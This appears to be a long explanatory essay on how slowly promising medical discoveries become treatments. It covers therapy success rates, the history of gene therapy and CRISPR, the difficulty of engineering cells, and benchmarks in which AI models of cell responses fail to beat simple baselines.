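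The study of 101 articles is least affected by this problem because its follow-up lasted about 20 years. Waters and Prasad's study is more affected, since its last articles date from 2009, about 11 years before the count ended, and one of its therapies took 12.1 years to be adopted. They describe 71 of the 88 therapies as having failed "to date", and a few of those may yet succeed. Ineichen and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding therapies with less than ten years of follow-up, which raised the approval rate from 4 to 5 percent. Some of the problem remains, because half of their approved therapies had needed about ten years or more.

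Analysts who work phase by phase count a programme only when it leaves a phase, either by moving on or by stopping, so a drug still in a trial counts as neither a success nor a failure. Schuhmacher and colleagues point out that this method misses drugs that skip a phase or go through two in a single trial. Their own method does not follow individual drugs, so skipped phases do not distort its results. But some of the 2,092 ingredients were still in trials when the count ended in 2022, which lowers the success rate, and others had started trials before the count began in 2006, which may raise it.

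Most of these rates somewhat underestimate eventual success because they include unfinished cases. This matters less for claims of rapid change, since a treatment that arrives after its forecast date still counts against the forecast.

### Delays measured only among the successes

Ineichen and colleagues report median times from the first animal study of five years to any human study, seven years to a randomised trial and ten years to approval. The ten-year median covers only the 14 therapies that won approval, not the 353 that didn't, so it can't be used to predict when a treatment that has just worked in mice will be ready. If 5 percent of therapies win approval and half of those take longer than ten years, the chance of approval within ten years is about 2.5 percent.

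The researchers say they could not estimate a median for all the therapies because fewer than half had moved on to human studies. The median for the successful ones is also uncertain because it is based on only 14 cases. The lower limit of its margin of error is four years, and the upper limit could not be estimated from the data. Ten years also looks short next to IQVIA's figures, in which human testing alone takes that long. One reason may be that for 49 of the therapies, the first published animal experiment came after the first human trial, as can happen when doctors are already using a treatment and scientists go back to find out how it works.

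Short follow-up also makes delays look shorter. A study with 15 years of follow-up cannot record a 30-year delay, so it counts slow successes as failures and includes only the faster ones in the median. The median time to adoption in the cancer study was 4.4 years, partly because many of the articles described drugs close to approval. The 2008 study could find much longer delays because it worked backwards from famous treatments. But because it included only famous treatments, it cannot be used to estimate the odds of success.

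A forecast therefore needs both the success rate and the delay. Based on industry records, a drug entering Phase I today has roughly a 7 to 13 percent chance of success. If successful drugs take about ten years, as IQVIA reports, only around half of them will arrive within a decade, so the chance of success within that time is about 3 to 7 percent. The chance is lower still for a discovery that has worked only in a dish or a mouse.

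### The rates side by side

The rows run from the earliest starting point to the latest, except that the cancer articles describe work at several stages.

| Starting group | Number of cases | Period or follow-up | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science articles that promised a medical use, 1979–1983 | 101 articles | To October 2002 | 27% reached a randomised trial, 19% a favourable one, 5% a licence, 1% extensive use | Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues |
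| Cancer articles with words such as "breakthrough", 1999–2009 | 88 articles, 70 claims | Median of 15 years | 19.3% of articles and 17.1% of claims led to adoption; 9.1% of articles had a link to longer survival | Waters and Prasad |
| Therapies tested in animals | 367 therapies | Any length of time | 45% reached a human study, 36% a randomised trial, 4% approval | Ineichen and colleagues |
| The same, without recent therapies | 281 therapies | More than 10 years since the first animal study | 50% reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial, 5% approval | Ineichen and colleagues |
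| Drugs for sudden injuries, already in human trials | 83 drugs | Animal studies from 1990–2010 | 3.6% won approval as the first of their kind for that injury | Entwistle and colleagues |
| Programmes entering Phase I | 9,704 programmes | 2011–2020 | 7.9% likelihood of approval | CPHI Online |
| Programmes entering Phase I | 10,954 programmes | 2014–2023 | 6.7% likelihood of approval | Chancellor |
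| Drugs in trials at 18 large companies | 2,092 active ingredients | 2006–2022 | 13.1% overall, or 14.3% as an average of the companies' rates | Schuhmacher and colleagues |

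## What separates editing a gene from curing a disease?

For many inherited diseases, doctors know exactly which gene is faulty, and since 2012 they have had a cheap way to change it, but progress has been slow. BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* counts about a dozen FDA-approved gene therapies for inherited diseases, more than three decades after the first trial. An edit leads to a cure only if doctors know which change will help, can get the editor into enough of the right cells, and can make that change and no other. The patient's immune system also has to tolerate the treatment, the benefit has to last, and someone has to make the treatment and pay for it.

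### The first trials and the long stall

In September 1990, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took white blood cells from Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old whose immune system did not work because she lacked an enzyme. They used a virus to add a working gene for the enzyme and put the cells back. DeSilva's health improved, but she was also taking the enzyme as a drug, so nobody could tell how much the gene had helped. Within about five years, American officials had cleared more than 100 gene therapy trials. In December 1995, a panel led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky reviewed the field for the NIH and found that no trial had definitively shown a benefit to patients. It also blamed researchers and their sponsors for overselling their results.

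Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, which prevents the liver from clearing the ammonia the body makes when it breaks down protein. He controlled it with drugs and a strict diet, and he volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania trial testing the safety of a gene therapy that might one day help babies with the severe form. On 13 September 1999, doctors injected a virus carrying a working gene into the artery that supplies his liver. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, his organs failed, and he died four days later. The FDA then halted the university's gene therapy trials.

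The first clear success came in 2000, when doctors in Paris reported that they had given working immune systems to babies with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency by adding the missing gene to the babies' bone marrow cells. But the virus they used to deliver the gene inserts it at unpredictable places in the chromosomes, and in some cells this switched on a neighbouring gene that promotes growth. Across the Paris trial and a similar one in London, five of the 20 boys developed leukaemia, and one died.

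Investors left, and researchers spent much of the next decade on safer viruses. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, Europe approved its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012, and the United States approved its first for an inherited disease, a form of blindness, in 2017. In *The Augmented Human Being*, Church (2016) put the number of gene therapies in trials at 2,000, when Europe had approved one and the United States none. These figures show that far more therapies had been tried than approved, but they do not give a success rate because many of the trials were still running.

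### What CRISPR changed

Most early gene therapies added a working gene and left the faulty one in place, although biologists already knew a way to change the faulty gene itself. *Врачи впервые собрали генный редактор под мутацию одного младенца* (Antipov, 2026) describes a 1994 experiment in which Maria Jasin's team cut the DNA of mouse cells at a chosen spot and supplied a matching piece of DNA. The cells used this piece as a template to repair the cut, copying the new sequence into their own DNA. But each new target needed a new cutting protein.

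In 2012, a team led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed that CRISPR removed this difficulty. Its cutting protein, Cas9, is the same for every target, so a laboratory only has to change the guide, which is made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The method worked in human cells by January 2013, and Church recalls that a laboratory could get started with a $50 order from a non-profit supplier.

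Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell usually rejoins the ends, often losing or adding a few letters. This works well for disabling a gene but poorly for correcting one. Repair from a template is more accurate, but it works mainly in dividing cells. Base editing, introduced in 2016, chemically converts one letter into another without cutting both strands. Prime editing, introduced in 2019, can also replace or insert short stretches of DNA.

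### Knowing which change helps

Sickle cell disease comes from one wrong letter in a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The altered protein deforms red blood cells, which then block small vessels and cause severe pain. In the 1950s, biologists traced the disease to a single change in the protein. Yet Casgevy, the first approved CRISPR treatment, does not correct the wrong letter.

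Casgevy instead builds on the observation that babies with sickle cell disease stay well for their first months, while their blood still contains the form of haemoglobin they made before birth. In 2008 a laboratory led by Orkin, who had co-chaired the critical 1995 review, showed that a gene called BCL11A turns this form off. Casgevy disrupts a stretch of DNA that blood-forming cells need to keep BCL11A active, so the patient starts making fetal haemoglobin again. Because the aim is to disable that stretch of DNA, the cell's repair of the cut doesn't have to be precise. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients with long enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that the United States approved Casgevy for sickle cell disease in December 2023 and for beta-thalassaemia, another disease of haemoglobin, in January 2024.

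The CRISPR work took 11 years, but it depended on decades of research into which genetic change would help. For most diseases, nobody has found an equivalent of BCL11A.

### Reaching enough of the right cells

Blood diseases came first because doctors can edit blood-forming stem cells outside the body, which avoids having to deliver the editor to the right cells inside it. They collect the cells, edit them in a laboratory, check the result, and return them to the patient, where each surviving stem cell can make blood for years. But doctors must first use chemotherapy to destroy the stem cells still in the bone marrow, which can cause infertility and leaves the patient open to infection for weeks. Li (2026), in *Gene therapy shows sustained benefit in Wiskott–Aldrich syndrome*, summarises results from over two dozen patients with an inherited immune disorder who received their own cells with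 a gene added. They had severe infections and serious bleeding less often afterwards, but serious infections were common during early recovery.

Doctors cannot take out an organ such as the liver, edit it and put it back, so the editor has to travel through the body. It usually goes inside the shell of a virus or in lipid nanoparticles, tiny droplets of fat like those in some COVID-19 vaccines. Nanoparticles injected into the blood end up mostly in the liver, which is why so many treatments of this kind are for liver diseases. Correcting only some of the liver's cells can also be enough to treat a disease such as phenylketonuria, in which a component of protein builds up in the blood and damages the brain. The corrected cells clear the substance from blood that serves the whole body. In mice with the disease, Musunuru and Ahrens-Nicklas corrected 26 percent of the target genes across the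 whole liver in one group and 40 percent in another.

Muscle is much harder to treat. In Duchenne muscular dystrophy, muscles waste away because they lack a structural protein, and repairing fibres in the leg does not help the heart. Doctors therefore have to reach a large share of the body's muscle, which takes very high doses. The first CRISPR therapy for Duchenne in humans had only a limited effect, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Duchenne-Muskeldystrophie* (2026).

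### Making the intended change and no other

A CRISPR guide matches a target about 20 letters long, and the human genome has about three billion letters. An exact second match is unlikely, but Cas9 sometimes cuts where the match is imperfect. In a random sequence the length of the genome, a typical guide would have roughly ten sites that differ from the target by three letters and carry the short marker Cas9 needs to cut. Real genomes contain many repeats, so some guides have far more. Laboratories therefore choose guides with few near matches, then sequence treated cells to look for stray cuts.

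Another problem is that base editors can convert letters near the intended one. When Musunuru and Ahrens-Nicklas used human cells to test editors for the infant they treated in 2025, some combinations did this. The extra changes were harmless in principle, because the gene still specified the same protein.

Small trials cannot rule out rare harms. If 30 patients receive a treatment and none develops cancer, the true risk could still be as high as about 10 percent. The leukaemias in the immune-deficiency trials took years to appear, and BioPharma Dive reports that cancer cases in studies of newer gene therapies have renewed the concern. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on NGS Methods for Genome Editing Products* (2026) describes standards the FDA proposed in April 2026 for how developers should search for stray edits and damaged chromosomes before human trials.

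### Avoiding immune reactions

Viruses are good at delivering genes because they have evolved to enter cells, but the immune system attacks them. Some patients already have antibodies from an ordinary infection, and doctors may have to turn them away. Treated patients usually develop antibodies too, so a second dose would fail. The risk of a dangerous reaction also rises with the dose, which is a particular problem for muscle diseases because they require high doses. Two patients died after receiving Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and BioPharma Dive describes the standoff that followed between the company and the FDA in 2025.

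Nanoparticles contain no viral proteins, so doctors can give several doses and start with a low one. Some danger remains. A patient died in a trial of Intellia's nanoparticle-delivered CRISPR treatment for a heart disease, though the death alone does not prove that the treatment was to blame.

### Making the benefit last

Most current gene therapies delivered inside the body use a virus whose DNA usually stays outside the chromosomes. This lowers the risk of cancer, but it also means the added gene isn't copied when a cell divides. As a child's liver grows, the share of cells carrying the gene shrinks. If a treatment reaches 40 percent of a baby's liver cells, only about 10 percent will carry the gene once the number of cells has quadrupled.

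An edit to the chromosome avoids this dilution because cells copy it whenever they divide. Xinhua's *Gene editing approach could provide lasting treatment for rare liver disease* (2026) reports a test of this idea in OTC deficiency, the disease that Gelsinger had. Samantha Ginn's team in Australia repaired the gene in its natural location, and the enzyme then worked in up to 40 percent of liver cells in laboratory models and up to 48 percent of liver cells from patients. These results, 27 years after Gelsinger's death, are at the "dish" and "animal" levels. Researchers would have to follow treated children until they grow up to learn whether the repair lasts through childhood.

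### Making the treatment and paying for it

A treatment can work biologically and still fail for lack of buyers. Glybera, which treated a rare disorder of fat metabolism, cost over a million dollars a dose. Its maker let the European licence lapse in 2017, after almost nobody had bought it. BioPharma Dive reports that BioMarin withdrew a gene therapy for haemophilia after slow sales. Only a few gene therapies have come into wide use, even where insurers pay for them.

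The fewer patients a disease has, the fewer people there are to share the cost of development. In *How one family gave a critical boost to gene therapy research*, Lupkin (2026) describes a family affected by Sanfilippo syndrome, a rare inherited disease, that raised millions of dollars for research. The FDA approved a gene therapy for the disease in 2026. But most rare diseases don't have a family that can raise that much. The problem is worst when a treatment suits only one person. Church has said that if everyone needed a custom drug that cost half a billion dollars to produce, "then we're broke".

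### One infant in 2025

KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with a severe deficiency of carbamoyl phosphate synthetase 1 (CPS1), an enzyme that, like OTC, helps the liver clear ammonia. *Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that the deficiency affects about one in 1.3 million people. Many babies with the severe form die, and survivors may have brain damage. Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru led a team that designed a base editor to correct one wrong letter in KJ's copy of the gene.

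They went from diagnosis to treatment in only about seven months. *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing* reports that this included tests in cells with KJ's mutation, a test of the drug's effect in mice and a safety study in monkeys. KJ received a low first dose in nanoparticles in February 2025, a dose three times as large about a month later, and a third dose in April. After the first two, he could eat more protein, needed half as much medication to control his ammonia, and recovered from viral infections without the dangerous rise in ammonia they can cause. His liver enzymes rose temporarily, a sign of mild liver stress, but he had no serious side effects.

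A year after his first dose, KJ was walking and talking, but he still takes medication. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026), which treated him, quotes Ahrens-Nicklas as saying "this treatment isn't a cure". His doctors judged a liver biopsy too risky, so nobody knows what share of his cells carry the correction. The evidence that the edit worked is indirect, but without the edit it is hard to explain how a child with such a severe form of the disease could eat more protein on less medication.

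### What followed in 2026

KJ's case quickly changed what American regulators would consider. In February 2026 the FDA published a draft "plausible mechanism" framework for treatments aimed at so few patients that a randomised trial is usually not feasible. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the agency would treat every version of an editor as the same drug, even though each has a different guide. One trial could then enrol children with faults in any of seven genes that the liver needs to clear ammonia, and good results in as few as five to ten patients might be enough for approval.

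FDA later issued further drafts. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in the Development of Human Gene Therapy Products* (June 2026) covers how developers can reuse what they learned from earlier products. *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (October 2026) covers applications for approval and the monitoring of patients afterwards. The agency took comments on it until 27 November. None of these drafts is binding.

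Treatment has moved more slowly than regulation. In March, KJ's doctors were still hoping for clearance to start the seven-gene trial, according to the patients' organisation NUCDF (2026). According to a copy of its registry entry at Tundra Space, the trial is due to enrol seven children aged up to five, start in August 2026 and finish in July 2028. KJ still appears to be the only child to have received a custom-made base editor. In July, however, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) announced a federal award of up to $38.9 million over five years for personalised editing.

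Editors designed for groups of patients have progressed further. Intellia's CRISPR treatment for a rare swelling disorder succeeded in a late-stage trial, BioPharma Dive reports. The Biotech Times' *Beam Therapeutics reports base editing proof of concept in GSDIa trial* (2026) describes two patients with a liver disease that makes blood sugar fall dangerously low between meals. After one dose of a base editor, both could fast for 15 hours and stop taking the starch supplements that had kept their sugar up. The account comes from the company, and two patients are too few to estimate how often the treatment works.

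### What one success shows about other patients

KJ's treatment proves that a team can quickly complete every biological step in one patient, but it provides very little evidence of how often this will happen. By the usual statistical standard, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5 percent. If all seven children in the next trial do well, the true rate could still be as low as about 59 percent, though that would be far better than the record of most new treatments.

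The doctors also had a favourable case. They knew which DNA letter was wrong, an existing type of editor could correct it, the target organ was the liver, and a blood test for ammonia could show within weeks whether the child was improving. Patients with a brain or muscle disease would have few of these advantages.

In an interview with CGTLive, KJ's doctors stressed that the drug "won't actually work for anyone else", since nobody else shares his mutation. But doctors could use the same method for other patients. The nanoparticle and the editing protein can stay the same while the guide changes, so doctors should learn a good deal from treating one child about dosing and immune reactions in the next. They will learn less about stray edits, because each guide nearly matches different sites elsewhere in the genome.

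Even complete success in treating CPS1 deficiency would not show up in national statistics, because at one case in 1.3 million, only about three babies a year in the United States would be born with it. OTC deficiency is more common, but more than 500 different mutations can cause it. Ginn's team calls treatments for single mutations impractical for that reason, and proposes one repair that works whatever the mutation. Treating many rare diseases could together make a large difference, but only if the cost of each new version of a treatment falls a long way.

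### Diseases with hundreds of genetic causes

Most people die of diseases that are not caused by a single faulty gene. Type 2 diabetes, in which the body gradually loses control of its blood sugar, is an example. *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity in type 2 diabetes pathophysiology* (Suzuki et al., 2024) compared the DNA of more than 2.5 million people, about 428,000 of them with the disease, and found 1,289 separate genetic signals at 611 places in the genome. Most of these signals raise or lower a person's risk only slightly.

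Even after linking a DNA letter to a disease, researchers may not know which letter to edit. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a letter that is more common in people with diabetes may do nothing itself and only sit near one that does. Once researchers find the right letter, they still have to work out where it acts, which for diabetes could be the pancreas, liver, fat or brain. *Is Precision Medicine Possible?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that different people get the same common disease through different combinations of genes. An edit that helps one patient may therefore be pointless in another. The known variants also usually account for only a fraction of the inherited risk, and diet and other habits matter too.

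Delivery gets harder with every extra site. Suppose an editor makes each of ten changes in 40 percent of liver cells, independently of the others. Only about one cell in 10,000 would then get all ten. Cells with some of the changes might still help, but each added guide would cause its own unintended edits.

### The case for editing many sites

Some geneticists think this will become practical, starting with embryos. An embryo begins as a single cell, so an edit made at that stage would reach every cell in the body. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues calculated in *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025) that changing a fairly small number of well-chosen variants could in theory greatly reduce a person's risk of diabetes, heart disease, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease. Such large effects are possible because most people carry only some of the protective variants, and an edited embryo could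 have all the most powerful ones. The researchers expect the technique to become feasible within about three decades.

The calculation assumes that researchers have identified the DNA letters that cause the differences in risk, that the effects add up, and that the changes do no harm elsewhere. The last assumption is doubtful, because a variant that protects against one disease can raise the risk of another. Mistakes would also pass to the person's descendants, and many countries forbid heritable editing. Even if the editing worked perfectly, it would not help people already alive, and decades would pass before the edited children reached the age at which these diseases usually begin.

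Some evidence suggests that cells can survive many edits. In 2015 Church's laboratory disabled all 62 copies of a virus in the genome of pig cells, as part of the effort to make pig organs safe for transplants. Two years later, he and others reported live piglets in which they had disabled all 25 copies. But disabling the copies was much easier than precisely changing dozens of unrelated letters, because the copies were so alike that the same guides could find them all, and the aim was only to break them.

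A more immediate route is to edit a single gene that has a large effect on a common disease. People born with a broken copy of a gene called PCSK9 have unusually low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, and otherwise seem healthy. In 2025, Verve Therapeutics, a company that Musunuru co-founded, reported that one infusion of a base editor aimed at PCSK9 had cut harmful cholesterol by about half in the few patients who received the highest dose. Heart disease is so common that such a treatment could noticeably lower national death rates. But cheap pills already lower cholesterol, so regulators will want strong evidence that a permanent change is safe, and showing that the edit prevents heart attacks will take thousands of patients and several years.

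## Why are cells harder to engineer than circuits?

The gene edits that work best today repair or disable a single gene whose role doctors already understand. To go much further, biologists would have to predict how a cell will respond to an untested change, as an electrical engineer predicts how a new circuit will behave. People in the chip industry and people in drug research have argued for almost twenty years about whether biology can become that predictable.

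### Andy Grove's complaint and the replies to it

During Andy Grove's decades at the chip maker Intel, the number of transistors on a chip grew at least a millionfold. Over the same period, levodopa remained the main drug for Parkinson's disease, which Grove had. In November 2007 he told the Society for Neuroscience that something was badly wrong with medical research. He gave his reasons in a Newsweek interview, *A Research Revolution* (Begley, 2007). He thought drug companies lacked the drive to get products to customers, and that peer review of grants discouraged unusual ideas.

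Andy Grove's best argument was about how chipmakers and drug companies respond to failure. Begley reports in *Andy Grove Where Are the Cures* that Intel's new production lines always turned out many faulty chips, and that its engineers studied the process until they found the cause. Drug companies tend to drop a compound when a trial fails. But a trial compares averages, so if a drug helps one patient in ten a great deal and does nothing for the other nine, the average benefit is small, and the company may drop a drug that would have helped some patients.

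Derek Lowe, a drug-discovery chemist, replied that medical research is harder than chip research, partly "because we didn't build" living things. He called Grove's mistake the Grove fallacy. A chip designer starts with complete plans of the previous chip, while a biologist has to work out the plans from a finished organism that evolved over billions of years. The biologist PZ Myers added, in *Why was Andrew Grove speaking at the Society for Neuroscience?* (Freethought Blogs, 2007), that Intel improves a chip by throwing out the old model, while doctors have to repair the patient they have.

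In 2018 Vijay Pande, a Stanford professor who invests in biotechnology for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sided with Grove in Scientific American's *How to Engineer Biology*. He accepted that biologists are still discovering how life works, but argued that people have always built things from materials they only partly understood, by learning how those materials behave. His best example is CAR-T therapy, in which researchers join pieces of known proteins into a new receptor that directs a patient's immune cells against a cancer. He expected steady progress once laboratories used robots, agreed on measures of success and broke large goals into steps, as NASA did on the way to the Moon. In *Welcome to the Bioengineering Culture Clash* (2020), he counted CRISPR among the tools and treatments that are "engineered, not discovered". The first approved CRISPR treatment was both engineered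 and discovered, because it depended on the discovery of the gene that turns off fetal haemoglobin.

Some of Pande's optimism also rests on faulty arithmetic. He writes that improvements of only 30 percent a year cut costs a thousandfold in a decade. Such improvements compound to about fourteenfold, and a thousandfold improvement would require doubling every year.

Keith Robison, a computational biologist, replied in *No, the Groves Fallacy Can't be Retired Yet* (Omics! Omics!, 2018) that NASA could plan in steps because it knew most of them beforehand, whereas nearly every new drug reveals biology that nobody expected. He compared a drug developer to an engineer who has to repair a corroded bridge without being able to look at the steel. The engineer knows only that the bridge shakes, and has to spray repair material on passing cars and hope that enough drips off.

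In *Failure* (Omics! Omics!, 2018), Robison compared bridge collapses with the failure of a drug he had worked on. When a bridge collapses, investigators can search the wreckage and often trace the collapse to one part. The drug, IPI-926, was a cancer treatment with excellent results in mice and encouraging ones in early human trials. Its developer stopped a pancreatic cancer trial early because patients on the drug were dying faster than those not taking it. Robison could list several possible explanations but saw no practical way to tell which was right.

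One of Grove's supporters, a reader who had worked in both industries, replied that biologists often blame a failed experiment on a "bad batch of reagents" without finding out what was wrong with it, and don't control all the variables they could. Robison himself expects automation and better record-keeping to help. The two sides still disagree about how much good lab practice can achieve, which depends on how well cells meet the conditions that engineering needs.

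### What engineers rely on

Conde and Pande (2018), in *When (and How) Biology Becomes Engineering*, describe engineering as building with parts whose behaviour the builder already knows. A 100-ohm resistor behaves the same way in a radio as in a lift. Engineers can also calculate what a design will do before building it. The current through a resistor is the voltage divided by the resistance, so 5 volts will drive 0.05 amperes through a 100-ohm resistor. Engineers can combine such rules to calculate what very large circuits will do.

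Engineers also need tests that are quick enough to repeat many times. Making a new chip takes months, which is no faster than many biology experiments, but chip designers can first try thousands of versions in a simulation. They trust the simulation because the parts are predictable.

### Genetic parts depend on their surroundings

Synthetic biology is the attempt to design living things in this way. Its founders hoped to assemble organisms from standard stretches of DNA, such as promoters, which control how often a cell reads the gene next to them. In 2000 Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built a simple clock in the bacterium *E. coli* from three genes, each turning off the next. Their equations showed that the circuit could oscillate, but it did so in only about 40 percent of the cells, and irregularly, partly because a cell holds so few copies of some molecules that chance affects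 the timing. In 2016 Johan Paulsson's laboratory published a redesigned version that kept regular time.

Researchers and students have contributed thousands of parts to a public registry that began at MIT, but SynBioBeta's *Five things big pharma and its investors could learn from synthetic biology* concedes that a library of standard parts has been "difficult to achieve". The same promoter can be strong next to one gene and weak next to another, because the neighbouring DNA affects how the cell's machinery attaches. Genes also compete for the cell's limited supply of ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. If a new gene uses a fifth of the ribosomes, the output of the other genes may fall by about a fifth, even though those genes are unchanged.

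Careful design reduces the problem. In 2013 Vivek Mutalik and colleagues described a set of *E. coli* parts that brought a gene's output to within a factor of two of the target about 93 percent of the time. But if the errors are independent, the chance that ten genes all fall within that range is only about 48 percent.

Circuits that only have to distinguish "high" from "low" can tolerate larger errors. In 2016 Christopher Voigt's laboratory at MIT used a program called Cello to design 60 logic circuits for *E. coli*, and 45 of them worked correctly in every state without further adjustment. This is good evidence for Pande's view that biologists can design with imperfectly understood parts. But the largest of these circuits used only ten regulators, while a modern chip has billions of transistors.

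### Cells compensate, mutate and compete

Changing one part of a cell often has less effect than biologists expect, because other parts make up for it. Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and in good conditions the cell can survive the loss of any one of roughly 5,000 of them. This resilience makes it hard to find out what a gene does. It also means that when an engineer blocks one chemical pathway, the cell may divert the material into another.

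Engineered cells also evolve. A cell that spends energy on making a product usually grows more slowly than one that has lost the ability to make it. If one cell in a million starts as a non-producer, and non-producers double 1.4 times for every doubling of the producers, non-producers will make up half the population after the producers have doubled 50 times. A single yeast cell has to double about 54 times to fill a 200,000-litre tank at 100 million cells per millilitre, so a fault too rare to notice in the laboratory can ruin a factory batch.

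Experiments on cells are slow, too. Building new DNA and testing it in bacteria usually takes days to weeks, and work in animals takes months. Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor, points out in *Four Decades Of Hacking Biotech And Yet Biology Still Consumes Everything* (LifeSciVC, 2017) that a 28-day toxicity study takes months from start to final report, however much the sponsor pays. A team that needs two weeks for each round of experiments can complete only 26 rounds in a year. It can test many designs at once, but it has to wait for the results of one round before using them to design the next.

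### The simplest cell still has unexplained genes

One way to deal with complexity is to remove as much of it as possible. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic copy of a bacterial genome, with 901 genes, into a cell. They then tried to remove every gene the cell could live without. Their first designs, based on what biologists knew about each gene, didn't produce living cells. So they disrupted genes at random to see which ones mattered, and discovered pairs of genes that did the same job, so that the cell could lose either gene but not both.

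In 2016 a team led by Clyde Hutchison and Craig Venter reported a cell that could live and divide in the laboratory with only 473 genes. Nobody knew the specific function of 149 of them, nearly a third. The team had built the whole genome from chemicals and knew its full sequence, but for those 149 genes they knew only that the cell died or grew poorly without them.

Biologists have since worked out what some of these genes do. By 2019, about 90 genes still had unclear functions in a sturdier version of the cell with 493 genes, and Stanford University's more recent count is still above 70. In 2021, another team investigated why the 473-gene cells grew into irregular shapes and sizes. Putting back seven genes made the cells divide normally, but only two of the seven had a known role in cell division.

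The minimal cell can also evolve away from its design. Jay Lennon's laboratory at Indiana University reported in 2023 that removing so many genes had cut the cell's fitness, meaning how well it grows in competition with other cells, by about half. Over the next 2,000 generations, which took less than a year, mutations restored all of the lost fitness.

### From a yeast strain to a factory

Synthetic biology's best-known industrial microbe is a yeast that makes artemisinic acid, which chemists can convert into the malaria drug artemisinin. The drug usually comes from a plant, sweet wormwood. In 2004 the Gates Foundation gave $42.6 million to a project that included Jay Keasling's laboratory at Berkeley and Amyris, a company he had co-founded. Their yeast made about 0.1 grams of the acid per litre in 2006 and 25 grams in 2013. To raise the yield, the researchers had to find plant enzymes they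 hadn't known they needed and switch to another strain of yeast. Keasling told Nature in 2010 that the work had already taken roughly 150 person-years.

The drug company Sanofi began commercial production in 2013, and the yeast worked as its designers had promised. But the price of artemisinin from plants then fell below $250 a kilogram, while Sanofi's version cost at least $350, and the company made none in 2015.

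Amyris used related chemistry to make farnesene, an oil for fuels and cosmetics, but had trouble scaling up production. A 200,000-litre tank holds 100,000 times as much as a two-litre laboratory vessel. If the two have the same shape, each litre in the large tank has only about a forty-sixth as much wall to lose heat through. Sugar and oxygen also mix unevenly in a large tank, so cells move in and out of areas where either is scarce. Amyris had forecast that it would make 40 to 50 million litres of farnesene in 2012, but withdrew the forecast that February.

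Four years later, Amyris scientists described a yeast with a redesigned metabolism that made 25 percent more farnesene from the same amount of sugar and needed 75 percent less oxygen. It kept producing for two weeks in 200,000-litre tanks. The engineering had succeeded, but years later than the company had planned. Amyris filed for bankruptcy protection in 2023, after heavy spending on consumer brands had added to its losses.

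### Testing AI models against simple arithmetic

An accurate model of the cell would let biologists try out designs in software, as chip designers do. Researchers have trained large AI models, called foundation models, on measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells. To test these models, researchers often change the activity of one or two genes in real cells and check how well the model predicts the changes in all the others.

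Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately crude methods. They used data on leukaemia cells in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models could learn from all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the results for the other 62 pairs. The crude method simply added the separate effects of genes A and B:

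*predicted activity = activity after A + activity after B − activity in untreated cells*

If another gene has an activity of 10 in untreated cells, 12 after a change to A and 13 after a change to B, the method predicts 15 after both changes. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this method, even though it used no data on pairs.

Addition is hard to beat because the combined effect of two genes is usually close to the sum of their separate effects. Only about 4 percent of the measurements differed from that sum by more than chance would explain. But a model is most useful for finding these exceptions, and none of the seven models found them better than a method that always predicts no change.

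The researchers also tested how well the models predicted the effects of changing single genes that had not been changed in their training data. No deep-learning model consistently did better than simply predicting the average response. The most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in a different cell line. All the data came from cancer cells, which may behave unusually, but other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found that a simple method beat the leading deep-learning models, and *Systema* found that averages did about as well as established models across ten datasets. *VCBench* (2026) found that nine models had limited success in predicting the effects of genetic and chemical changes absent from their training data.

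The results depend partly on how researchers score the predictions. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures and concludes that "the jury is still out".

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, holds an annual public contest for such models. In 2025, more than 1,200 teams predicted how human embryonic stem cells would respond when researchers turned down the activity of particular genes. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* says the models did not yet consistently beat naive methods on all measures, and almost all had a larger average error than the baseline. The scoring encouraged this because one measure rewarded predictions that were easy to tell apart, which teams could achieve by exaggerating every change, and they lost no points when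 their error exceeded the baseline's. The winners combined a neural network with ordinary statistics because AI alone had not consistently done better than statistics.

The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in cell lines for which they had only measurements of undisturbed cells. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), biologists need this kind of prediction because many important cells, including rare types and some diseased cells, are difficult or impossible to experiment on directly.

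The new score is an average of six measures, as Wang, Yuan and colleagues explain in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026). A team that predicts the average response for every gene gets 0, and a repeat of the real experiment would get 1. The median on the preliminary leaderboard was 0.071. In the final results, the sequencing company Illumina won with 0.4399 and two independent researchers came second with 0.3348, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026).

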